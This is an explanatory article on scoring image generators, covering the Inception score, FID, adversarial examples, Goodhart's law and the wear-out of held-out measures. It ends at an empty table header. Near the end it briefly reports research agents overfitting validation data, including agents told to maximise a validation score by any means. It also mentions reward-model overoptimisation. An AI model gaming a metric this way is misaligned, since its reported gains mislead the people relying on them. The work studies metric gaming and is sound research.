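# Checking an optimised metric against an independent one: the Inception score, FID and other held-out measures

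## Image generators, classifiers and the scores that judge them

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures resembling those in a collection of real ones. Current generators are neural networks, which perform long sequences of arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce a measured error.

The best-known automatic scores for comparing image generators are the Inception score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception score is high when an image classifier labels the generated pictures confidently and uses a wide range of labels across them. FID is low when the classifier's internal features have similar statistics for generated and real pictures. Each score is a proxy for a quality that nobody can compute directly, so the score can improve when the quality does not. One way to detect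 this is to check the pictures with a second score that nobody has optimised.

### How a generator makes a picture

Statisticians treat a collection of real images as draws from an unknown probability distribution, in which dogs on lawns are common and dogs with five legs are very rare. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) defines a generative model as any model that learns an estimate of that distribution from the examples. Some generative models can compute the estimated probability of a given picture, while others can only produce pictures.

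A generative adversarial network, or GAN, can only produce pictures. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real collection. The discriminator learns to tell real images from fake ones, while the generator learns to make it fail. The paper compares this to the contest between police and counterfeiters.

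A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise. A fixed procedure adds random noise to a real image in small steps until the original is gone, and a network learns to reverse those steps. The network can then start from pure noise and produce a new image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains the different mathematical ways to derive this method. Diffusion now underlies the leading generators of images, audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026).

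### Why nobody can simply mark the output

A program that names the object in a photograph is easy to test, because someone has labelled each photograph with the right name and one can count the errors. This method doesn't work for a generator that starts from random numbers, because no particular picture is the correct output.

Even when a task supplies an input, many different outputs may be acceptable. Goodfellow's tutorial gives the example of a network that predicts the next frame in a video of a turning head, which could move in several slightly different ways. A network trained to minimise the average squared difference from the true frame produces an average of the possible frames, in which the ears practically vanish and the eyes blur. This blurred frame gets a lower error than a sharp frame that shows a possible movement other than the true one.

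Comparing a generated picture pixel by pixel with its nearest training image is no more reliable. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) cropped a 28-by-28-pixel window from each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, then shifted the window diagonally one pixel at a time. The pictures looked almost the same, but in one example a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different training image the nearest match.

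A more principled test is likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real images it did not see in training. A good estimate of the real distribution should give these images a high probability. But *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) points out that a GAN contains no formula for the probability of an image. For many other models, the calculation is too large to carry out.

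Where likelihood is available, it turns out to say little about how the pictures look. Theis and colleagues show this with two constructions. A lookup table that stores training images and hands them back produces convincing pictures, but assigns poor likelihood to any new image. For the reverse case, take a good model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that outputs white noise, and build a mixture that draws from $p$ only 1% of the time. The likelihood of a real image $x$ under the mixture satisfies

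$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right] \;\ge\; \log p(x)-\log 100 .$$

Mixing in the noise lowers the model's log-likelihood by at most $\log 100$, about 4.61, whatever the size of the image. The log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands even for 32 by 32 pixel images, so a model that generates noise 99 times in 100 can keep nearly all of its log-likelihood score.

The remaining option is to have people judge the images. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to tell real CIFAR-10 images from an equal number generated by their best model. The workers got 78.7% right, while the researchers got more than 95% right. The workers' results also changed drastically once they received feedback on their mistakes. Scores that depend this much on who the judges are and how practised they are make it hard to compare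 models from different laboratories. Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception score as an alternative to human annotators.

### Realism and variety

An image generator has to produce images that are both realistic and varied. Each image should pass for a real one, and the whole set should range as widely as real images do. A person can judge realism one image at a time but has to look at many images to judge variety.

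GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different random inputs to the same output or to very similar ones. Goodfellow writes that total collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, and he mentions sets of images with several views of the same dog. Each view might be flawless, so someone who saw only one would not notice the collapse.

Variational autoencoders, an older family of generators that trains on an approximation to the likelihood, had a reputation for the opposite failure, producing poorer pictures than GANs but collapsing less. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) found evidence for this reputation. It also argues that a single number cannot distinguish between the two failures. Two generators with equal scores may have opposite faults, and a generator's score may rise because its images have become more realistic, even if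 they have also become less varied.

A generator that only copies images from a lookup table of its training data does well on realism and, if the table is large enough, on variety too. Barratt and Sharma warn that a generator that memorised a suitable part of its training data would earn an excellent Inception score.

### What the scoring network computes

Both the Inception score and FID rely on a classifier, which takes in an image and outputs a probability for each class it knows. These probabilities add up to 1. The classes here come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version holds about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The classes are oddly specific, and include the fox squirrel, the milk can, the threshing machine, the Japanese spaniel and several breeds of cat.

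Inception-v3 is a classifier that Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) described in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. Its top choice was wrong for 21.2% of ImageNet test photographs, and the right class was missing from its top five for 5.6%, which set a record at the time. An image passes through it in the following order:

1. The image enters as 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each.
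2. A long series of layers converts it into a coarse grid, 8 by 8, with 2,048 numbers at every position.
3. A pooling step condenses the grid into a single list of 2,048 numbers.
4. A final layer forms 1,000 weighted sums of those numbers, one per class.
5. A function called softmax exponentiates each sum and divides by the total, which gives the 1,000 probabilities.

The 2,048 numbers from step 3 are the network's features, and the classifier computes its class scores from them alone. The Inception score uses the final class probabilities, while FID uses the features. Any trained network that turns images into lists of numbers can be used in the same way, and it is called a feature network when a score depends on it.

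A decent reason to prefer features to pixels is that features seem to capture something general about pictures. Szegedy and colleagues observe that networks which classify better tend to improve many other vision tasks as well. But Inception-v3 was trained only to tell 1,000 classes apart. A dog with a badly placed leg still belongs to the same class, so training did not reward the network for recording the flaw.

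### Adversarial examples

A second weakness is vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network responds strongly although a person sees no matching change. In the standard illustration, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an unnoticeable change to the pixels.

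*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the method used to make that picture. For every colour value in the image, the method calculates whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would make the classifier's error larger, then shifts each value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the error. In the paper's ImageNet demonstration, that amount matched the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

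Such small changes have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with $n$, while the change per pixel stays at $\varepsilon$ however large the image is. An image entering Inception-v3 consists of 268,203 numbers. Random noise of the same strength has little effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel out.

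The procedure can be aimed at a chosen class, so that the classifier assigns a high probability to, say, "milk can" for a picture of nothing in particular. The same altered image often misleads several classifiers, including ones with a different design or different training data, so swapping one network for another does not guarantee an independent check. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also concluded that distance between network features is a flawed substitute for the difference a person sees, because two images that look identical can land in different classes.

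### Reporting a score, selecting on it, training on it

The target is the property people care about, which here is that generated images look real and vary as real ones do. A metric is a number meant to track the target. How much to trust a metric depends on how people have already used it.

In the mildest use of a score, a team finishes its generator by some other criterion, then computes the score once and publishes it. Salimans and colleagues intended the Inception score for this use, calling it a "rough guide" for models trained on an independent criterion. They warned that optimising the score directly would lead to adversarial examples.

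Using a score to select models puts more pressure on it. A team may save many versions of a generator during training and keep the one with the best score, or use the score to choose settings and network designs. The score isn't used to update the weights, but selection still favours versions that score better than they should. Barratt and Sharma noted in 2018 that researchers commonly used the Inception score this way. They also described a slower form of selection, in which each team only reports its score but the field builds on the models that scored well. They expected this effect to matter only if it continued for a long time.

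In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe how the research community collectively lowered FID for nearly a decade while using it only for evaluation. They then trained on it directly. During this training, a calculation runs backwards from the score through the feature network into the generator and determines the direction in which each weight moves. The adversarial recipe uses the same kind of calculation to change an image's pixels, but leaves all weights unchanged.

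A score is an optimised metric if it has influenced a model's training, tuning or selection, and a held-out measure if it has not. The same score can therefore be either, depending on how it has been used. FID is a held-out measure for a generator that nobody tuned with it, but it stops being one for the next version if the team uses the result to decide what to change.

### Learned features or a triggered network

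Suppose, then, that a generator's score has improved. Has the generator learned features of real images, or only what the scoring network responds to?

Learned features, in this sense, are properties of real images that the generator reproduces. (The word "features" also refers to the numbers inside a network such as Inception-v3.) Learned features can be real but incomplete. When Salimans and colleagues trained on ImageNet, an existing GAN design produced contiguous shapes with somewhat natural colour and texture, but no objects. Their improved version produced recognisable fur, eyes and noses, but combined them into animals with impossible anatomy. The generator had plainly learned something about animals, even though its images would not pass for photographs.

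Gao and colleagues showed that FID can improve while images get visibly worse. They froze the weights of a trained generator and searched for a single noise pattern to add to its images, with a lower FID as the only goal. The pattern they found improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but covered the images in clearly visible fine-grained artefacts.

Actual generators are harder to diagnose, because training on a score can produce both effects at once. Yang and colleagues report that such training improved the look of their images. They also report that held-out ImageNet photographs get an FID of 1.68 against the training set, while many recent generators reach about 1.5 or less. By that measure the generated images are more realistic than real photographs, yet people can still easily tell them apart.

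## Why a score that has been optimised needs a second measure

If pictures that fool nobody can get a better FID than photographs do, FID must respond to something besides realism and variety. For any metric $M$ one can write

$$M = T + e,$$

where $T$ is the target, on a scale where higher is better, and $e$ is the error, meaning everything else that moves the score. (For FID, where lower is better, reverse the sign.) A search for a high $M$ favours a high $T$ and a high $e$ alike, since either one raises the score.

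Part of the error in a score is due to chance, because a laboratory scores a generator on a limited number of images and another batch would give a slightly different number. The rest comes from differences between real and generated images that the metric does not register. If misplaced legs don't affect the score, a generator that misplaces legs gets too high a score, and using a larger batch of images doesn't correct this.

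Choosing the generator with the best score from several finished ones favours lucky results. It can also favour faults that the score doesn't detect, but only to the extent that the candidates already differ in them. Training a generator on the score can create new faults of this kind. If the quickest way to improve the score also causes a fault that the score doesn't detect, nothing in the training discourages it.

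### The optimiser's curse

Luck alone can make a winning score misleading. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for people who estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three projects each have a true value of 0, and the estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and with ten such projects it averages 1.54. In both cases the chosen project is still worth 0.

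Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $i$ be the project with the highest estimate $\hat v_i$, and $j$ the project with the highest true value $v_j$. Then $\hat v_i \ge \hat v_j$ and $v_i \le v_j$, so

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j .$$

The estimate for $j$ is right on average, so the right-hand side averages 0. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so the disappointment averages at least 0.

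Disappointment is smaller when the projects' true values differ, because the best project then tends to have the highest estimate. For three projects whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the noise apart, Smith and Winkler give an average disappointment of 0.54 (corrected in 2007 from 0.22). Disappointment is also smaller when the estimates share errors, since an error that raises all of them equally does not change which one is highest.

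Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation. This works if one knows how large the errors tend to be and how much the true values vary. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get those distributions, and nobody has them for an image score. A second measurement of the winner can be used instead, under a condition that a small calculation shows.

### Picking the best of 1,000

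Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate generators and two metrics, $M_1 = T + e_1$ and $M_2 = T + e_2$, where $T$ is the target and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors. Across the candidates, $T$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is independent of both errors, but the errors may be correlated with each other, with correlation $r$. The team picks the candidate with the highest $M_1$, then looks at its $M_2$.

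1. $M_1$ has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, which makes the winner's expected $M_1$ about 4.58.
2. $T$ and $e_1$ contribute equally to the variance of $M_1$, so each supplies half of the winning score on average. The winner's expected $T$ is 2.29.
3. The covariance of $e_2$ with $M_1$ is $r$. The winner's expected $e_2$ is therefore $\tfrac{r}{2}\times 4.58 = 2.29\,r$.
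4. Adding the two parts gives an expected $M_2$ of $2.29\,(1+r)$.

| Error correlation $r$ | Winner's $M_1$ | Winner's $T$ | Winner's $M_2$ | Correlation of $M_1$ and $M_2$ across all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.13 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.58 | 1 |

$M_2$ is right on average only if its errors are independent of the first measure's. In that case, the drop from 4.58 to 2.29 equals the error that selection picked up. At $r = 0.8$ the team sees a drop of less than half a point and will probably conclude that nearly all of the gain is real, when only half of it is.

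The last column can mislead a researcher who is choosing a second metric. In this example, the metric that agrees best with the first across many generators is the worst choice. Two metrics can agree closely because both have small errors or because they have the same errors, and a researcher can't tell which from the correlation between them.

### When more optimisation does harm

In the example, extra optimisation is wasteful but never harmful. The winner's expected $T$ is 1.09 with ten candidates, 2.29 with a thousand and 3.44 with a million. The lack of harm depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising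 the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely.

The law goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into four types:

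- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect metric also selects its noise. The 1,000 candidates are a case of this, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric escapes it.
- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches conditions in which the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows for.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the metric by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades and the pupils learn nothing more.
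- **Adversarial:** another party with different goals exploits the metric. In their story from colonial India, which may be a legend, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The regressional type is the mildest, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the example above, the correction halves the winning score. The extremal type is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range, and no formula fitted to ordinary generators will predict what happens there.

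A gradient search can leave that range in a few steps. Imagine a generator with just two adjustable numbers, both starting at 0. Raising $a$ improves the shapes, up to a point. Raising $b$ adds a faint texture that people dislike and the scoring network rewards:

$$T = 2a - a^2 - b^2, \qquad e_1 = 4b, \qquad M_1 = T + e_1 .$$

Gradient ascent on $M_1$ follows a straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$. At a fraction $s$ of the way, $M_1 = 10s - 5s^2$ and $T = 2s - 5s^2$. The metric keeps rising, from 0 to 5, but the target rises only to 0.2, at $s = 0.2$, and then falls to −3. The noise pattern that Gao and colleagues found by searching for a lower FID is a real example of this.

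A second metric that ignores the texture falls with $T$ and shows the problem early. One with four fifths of the first metric's weakness, $e_2 = 3.2b$, still ends at 3.4, well above where it started. Nothing in this example is random, so averaging over more images would not change the result.

The four types are easier to define than to recognise. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how language models are tested, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism. If the optimised metric improves and an independent one does not, the gain is suspect, but the cause could be noise, an unfamiliar range or a shortcut. Some shortcuts look reasonable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a metric that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by this metric yields longer answers that are no better.

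### Fresh images do not replace a fresh metric

A team that distrusts an optimised score can hold out data or hold out a metric. Holding out data means computing the same score on new images. This shows whether the old score was high by chance, but the scoring network stays the same. If Inception-v3 responds to a faint texture, it will respond to that texture in the next 50,000 images too.

As a rough illustration, suppose that in the worked example 80% of the variance in $e_1$ comes from the network's blind spots and 20% from chance variation in the batch. A fresh batch replaces only the 20%, so the old and new errors correlate at 0.8. The winner's score on fresh images then averages 4.13, against a true value of 2.29.

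An image generator needs a second measure because a good score on the first may not mean that its images are good. Held-out data is usually enough for a classifier, because matching the human labels is the accepted aim.

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and say that validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible. They treat every test score as a mix of the trait and effects of the method.

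Those effects can be large. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the word test. The ratings evidently reflected how children judge each other in general far more than courtesy.

By this standard, a second FID on fresh images checks reliability. Replacing Inception-v3 with another ImageNet classifier comes closer to testing validity, though perhaps not much closer, since adversarial images often fool several classifiers at once. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, and they suggest looking for shared method effects by measuring several different traits with each method. If traits that should be unrelated correlate across two methods, the methods probably have something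 in common. They expected this procedure to give evidence of relative validity at best. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which proposes an extension of the original framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method among the problems with later statistical versions.

### How selection uses up a held-out measure

A second metric works as a check only while nobody selects on it. If the team in the earlier example, with 1,000 candidates and $r = 0$, instead picks the candidate with the highest average of $M_1$ and $M_2$, the winner's expected $T$ rises from 2.29 to 2.65. But its expected $M_2$ is now 3.97, which overstates $T$ by 1.32. The team therefore needs a third measure to find out how good the generator is.

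Less obvious forms of selection have the same effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and one of two labels, chosen at random with equal probability, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on such data.

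The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set. She kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out set and was large enough in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set as well as the training set, because she had already used the held-out set to help choose the attributes.

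Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, is a program that sits between the analyst and the held-out data and compares the training and held-out answers to each question. If the answers are close, it confirms the training result and reveals nothing more. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns an estimate with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the analyst does not overfit too often. Its answers are no longer guaranteed to be accurate once the budget runs out.

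The general principle is that a held-out set wears out as information about it leaks into the choices people make. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound to put numbers on this. If the feedback from $n$ held-out examples could have taken only $N$ different forms, then for an error measure between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between measured and true error is at most

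$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

They apply this to a search that may test 50 models on 5,000 examples, where the only feedback is whether each model beats the best so far. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin is about 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A gradient search on a metric gets far more than one bit of feedback per attempt, because every step returns a direction for each weight in the generator.

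In ordinary research, reusing a test set has led to overfitting more slowly than it could in theory. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, although a fairly small number of well-chosen queries could in principle overfit them badly. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested for this overfitting by collecting new photographs with the original procedure. Accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, with Inception-v3 falling from 78.0% to 66.1%.

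Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of models hardly changed on the new ImageNet test set, and that each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning on the old test images had caused the fall, those gains should have shrunk on the new images, and the newest models should have dropped most. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports similar evidence from Kaggle, a website that runs prediction competitions, where public leaderboards predicted rankings on private data remarkably well, even with thousands of teams competing.

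A controlled experiment supports this. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared settings chosen on a separate validation set with settings chosen on the test set. On CIFAR-10, choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. In 48% of runs both methods chose the same settings, so there was no inflation. However, each search tried only 30 random settings and did not use earlier results to choose later ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about more intensive searches or years of reuse by a whole field.

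Automated research agents search harder, with mixed results. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six models to look for ways to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks from a subset of 32. Over 34 attempts, the estimation error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had feedback from only six models and fitted their peculiarities almost perfectly.

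Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting on eight larger datasets when their agents could see only scores or one-bit answers. They then gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. The amount of overfitting seems to depend heavily on what the agents can see and how hard they optimise.

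A gap between validation and test results can also come from noisy evaluation, rather than from optimising the validation score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that used one fixed, hidden dataset to guide its search and another to choose the final answer. Its performance kept improving from 24 to 72 hours of searching. They attribute the overfitting reported for earlier agents to noisy evaluation.

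Nearly all of this reassuring evidence concerns reused data, which a laboratory can replace by collecting more. A metric that no longer tracks quality after being optimised is harder to replace, and good metrics are likely to end up this way because people want to train on whatever measures quality best. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that evaluation metrics and the reward models used in training do the same job of scoring outputs. His example is BLEURT, a learned metric for generated text. Researchers introduced it in 2020 to evaluate other systems, and by 2021 they were testing it as a reward for training them.

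## The Inception score: what it computes and how it is inflated

The Inception score was the first widely used automatic score for image generators, according to *M3-Score* (2026). It is a single number that rewards both confident labels and a wide range of labels.

### From class probabilities to one number

The procedure of Salimans and colleagues needs only the generated images and a trained classifier, normally Inception-v3:

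1. Run each image $x$ through the classifier and record its class probabilities, $p(y\mid x)$.
2. Average these lists of probabilities over all the images. The result, $p(y)$, gives the share of each class in the whole set.
3. For each image, compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its own list from the average list, $\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$. This is 0 if the two lists are identical and grows as they come apart.
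4. Average the divergences over all the images.
5. Take the exponential.

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

The divergences are large when each image's list gives one class a high probability and that class varies across images. Salimans and colleagues added the exponential only to make the values easier to compare. They advise using a large set, such as 50,000 images, because the score partly measures variety.

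The logarithm of the score splits into two parts:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x)-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x).$$

$H(y)$ is the entropy of the average list, which is high when the set spreads evenly over many classes. $H(y\mid x)$ is the average entropy of the individual lists, which is high when the classifier is unsure what the images show. Barratt and Sharma point out that the difference is the mutual information between image and label, or how much seeing an image reduces uncertainty about its class.

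Entropy over $K$ classes lies between 0 and $\ln K$, so the difference cannot exceed $\ln K$, and it cannot fall below 0 because a KL divergence is never negative. The score therefore lies between 1 and the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet.

The exponential of an entropy can be read as an effective number of classes, since $K$ equally likely classes give $K$. The Inception score is then the effective number of classes in the whole set divided by the effective number over which the classifier spreads its probability for a single image.

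### An example with four classes

Suppose a classifier knows only four classes and gives each image a probability of 0.97 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others. If the generator's images spread evenly over the four classes, the average list is 0.25 for each. Every image then has the same divergence:

$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.25}+3\times 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.25}=1.3152-0.0966=1.2186,$$

and the score is $e^{1.2186}\approx 3.38$ out of a possible 4. Other generators compare as follows.

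| What the generator produces | Top probability | $H(y)$ | $H(y\mid x)$ | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied images, four classes | 0.97 | 1.386 | 0.168 | 3.38 |
| One fixed image for each of four classes | 0.97 | 1.386 | 0.168 | 3.38 |
| Varied images, two classes | 0.97 | 0.791 | 0.168 | 1.87 |
| Varied images, one class | 0.97 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 1.00 |
| Less clear images, four classes | 0.70 | 1.386 | 0.940 | 1.56 |

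The score drops sharply when a generator leaves out whole classes, but it can fail to detect repetition within a class. If the classifier gives the same probabilities to every picture of a cat, a thousand copies of one cat get the same score as a thousand different cats.

This matters for real generators, many of which take a class as input and produce a picture of it. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, describe BigGAN, a large GAN of this type. When sampling, they draw its random input numbers from a narrower range than in training, which improves individual pictures but makes them more alike. The narrower the range, the higher the Inception score, because the score does not penalise the lost variety.

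Training on less varied data has a similar effect. *Instance Selection for GANs* (2020) describes a GAN trained on only the more typical ImageNet photographs. Using 20% of the photographs instead of all of them raised its Inception score from 17.8 to 43.3. Part of the gain was genuine, since a separate measure of realism rose from 0.68 to 0.82. But recall, which measures variety as the share of real images lying close to generated ones in a feature network, fell from 0.66 to 0.49, and the Inception score did not reflect this loss.

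### Why exaggeration pays

The Inception score uses a classifier trained on real photographs, but the score is calculated from the generated images alone, without comparing them with real ones.

Barratt and Sharma illustrate the consequence with data in which each example is a single number from one of two equally common classes, centred on −1 and 1, that overlap considerably. The best possible classifier has low confidence near 0 and higher confidence further out. A generator that produces only enormous numbers, half negative and half positive, gets the maximum score of 2, although real examples look nothing like that. The real data score lower because many examples fall where the classes overlap.

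Salimans and colleagues had some evidence that the score agrees with human judgement. They asked online workers to tell generated CIFAR-10 images from real ones, and the workers' accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.4% when only the 1% of generated images with the best Inception scores were kept. Real photographs also scored highest in their comparison, and models that had even partly collapsed scored relatively low. But the generators in these tests had not been trained to maximise the score.

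### Near-perfect scores from noise

Barratt and Sharma gave the first clear demonstration of what happens when someone does optimise the score. The two-part formula tells an optimiser exactly what to aim for: every image should get a probability of 1 for some class, and every class should come up equally often. Their generator does this in a loop:

1. Take a starting image and choose one of the 1,000 classes.
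2. Apply the recipe for adversarial examples 100 times, each time shifting every colour value by 0.001 towards a higher probability for that class.
3. Output the image and go on to the next class with a new starting image, returning to the first class after the last.

The cycle through the classes pushes $H(y)$ towards its maximum, and the gradient steps push $H(y\mid x)$ towards 0.

Starting from images of random noise, the generator reached an Inception score of 986.10 out of a possible 1,000. Barratt and Sharma then started from the output of a Wasserstein GAN (an early GAN variant) that they had trained on CIFAR-10. The altered images scored 900.15, compared with about 10 or 11 for real CIFAR-10 photographs, but looked no more like natural images than before.

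The experiment shows that images with no realism at all can get a nearly perfect Inception score. It does not show that published scores of the time were inflated in this way, since no laboratory was running gradient steps on its images before scoring them. Barratt and Sharma did warn about two ordinary practices, early stopping and tuning on the score, which they expected to push models towards adversarial examples as well.

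*Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) is an early case of such tuning. It tried 27 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10 and chose the model with the highest Inception score on 50,000 images. That model scored 8.25 on 25,000 fresh images, against a previous record of 8.09. Using fresh images guards against a lucky batch, but not against choosing a model that scores well because it suits the peculiarities of the Inception network.

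Barratt and Sharma did not measure how much this selection inflated the result, so the size of the effect is unknown. Choosing among 27 models optimises the score far less strongly than taking 100 gradient steps on every image.

### One set of images, several scores

A gain of 0.16 is also small compared with the effect of changing the software. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with three implementations. The score was 11.2 with Inception-v2, an earlier design. With Inception-v3, it was 9.7 in the Torch library and 10.9 in Keras.

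The two Inception-v3 networks classify ImageNet photographs about equally well, with 77.2% and 77.7% accuracy. Their weights differ because training is partly random, and this changed the Inception score on CIFAR-10 by 11.5%. On ImageNet validation photographs, which neither network was trained on, the score differed by only 3.5%.

The Inception score is also poorly suited to CIFAR-10. The dataset's ten classes include cats, ships and trucks, but the classifier's most common predictions for its photographs include "moving van", "hartebeest" and "container ship". Barratt and Sharma also measured the entropy of the classifier's predictions, a measure of uncertainty that runs to about 10 bits. The average was 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation photographs, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 for random noise, which puts CIFAR-10 closer to noise than to ImageNet. They recommend using the original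 score only for generators trained on ImageNet, and otherwise using a classifier trained on the same dataset as the generator.

Computing the score from fewer images also lowers it. The usual procedure divides 50,000 images into ten chunks of 5,000, computes a score for each chunk and reports the mean. With one image per chunk, the image's list is also the average list, so the score is exactly 1 however good the image is. With two images per chunk, four equally common classes and a perfectly confident classifier, a quarter of the chunks contain one class and score 1, while the rest contain two classes and score 2. The mean is 1.75, although the full set would score 4.

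Chong and Forsyth, in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, prove that the score from a finite sample is too low on average. A small sample makes the spread over classes look less even than it is, which lowers $H(y)$. The size of the error depends on the generator, so giving two generators the same number of images does not make the comparison fair. They found that the score changes almost linearly with $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of images, so they compute it for several $N$ and extend the line to $1/N=0$ to estimate the score for an unlimited number of images.

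Barratt and Sharma propose a simpler way to remove the effect of chunking, which is to compute the average list once over all the images and leave out the exponential. The mean is then the same however the images are divided into chunks.

Researchers have not always agreed on these details, even within one specialty. *Object-Centric Image Generation from Layouts* (2020) reports that papers on generating images from a layout of objects had used three to five chunks, and that fewer chunks gave better scores for every method. One earlier paper had replaced Inception-v3 with a different classifier.

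### What real photographs score

Real photographs ought to provide a fixed point for judging generators, but their published scores vary widely. Barratt and Sharma got about 64 for the ImageNet validation set. Yang and colleagues got 232 for it in 2026. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, report 332 for ImageNet training photographs. Where papers state the image size, more of the pattern is visible:

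| Source | Real ImageNet photographs | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
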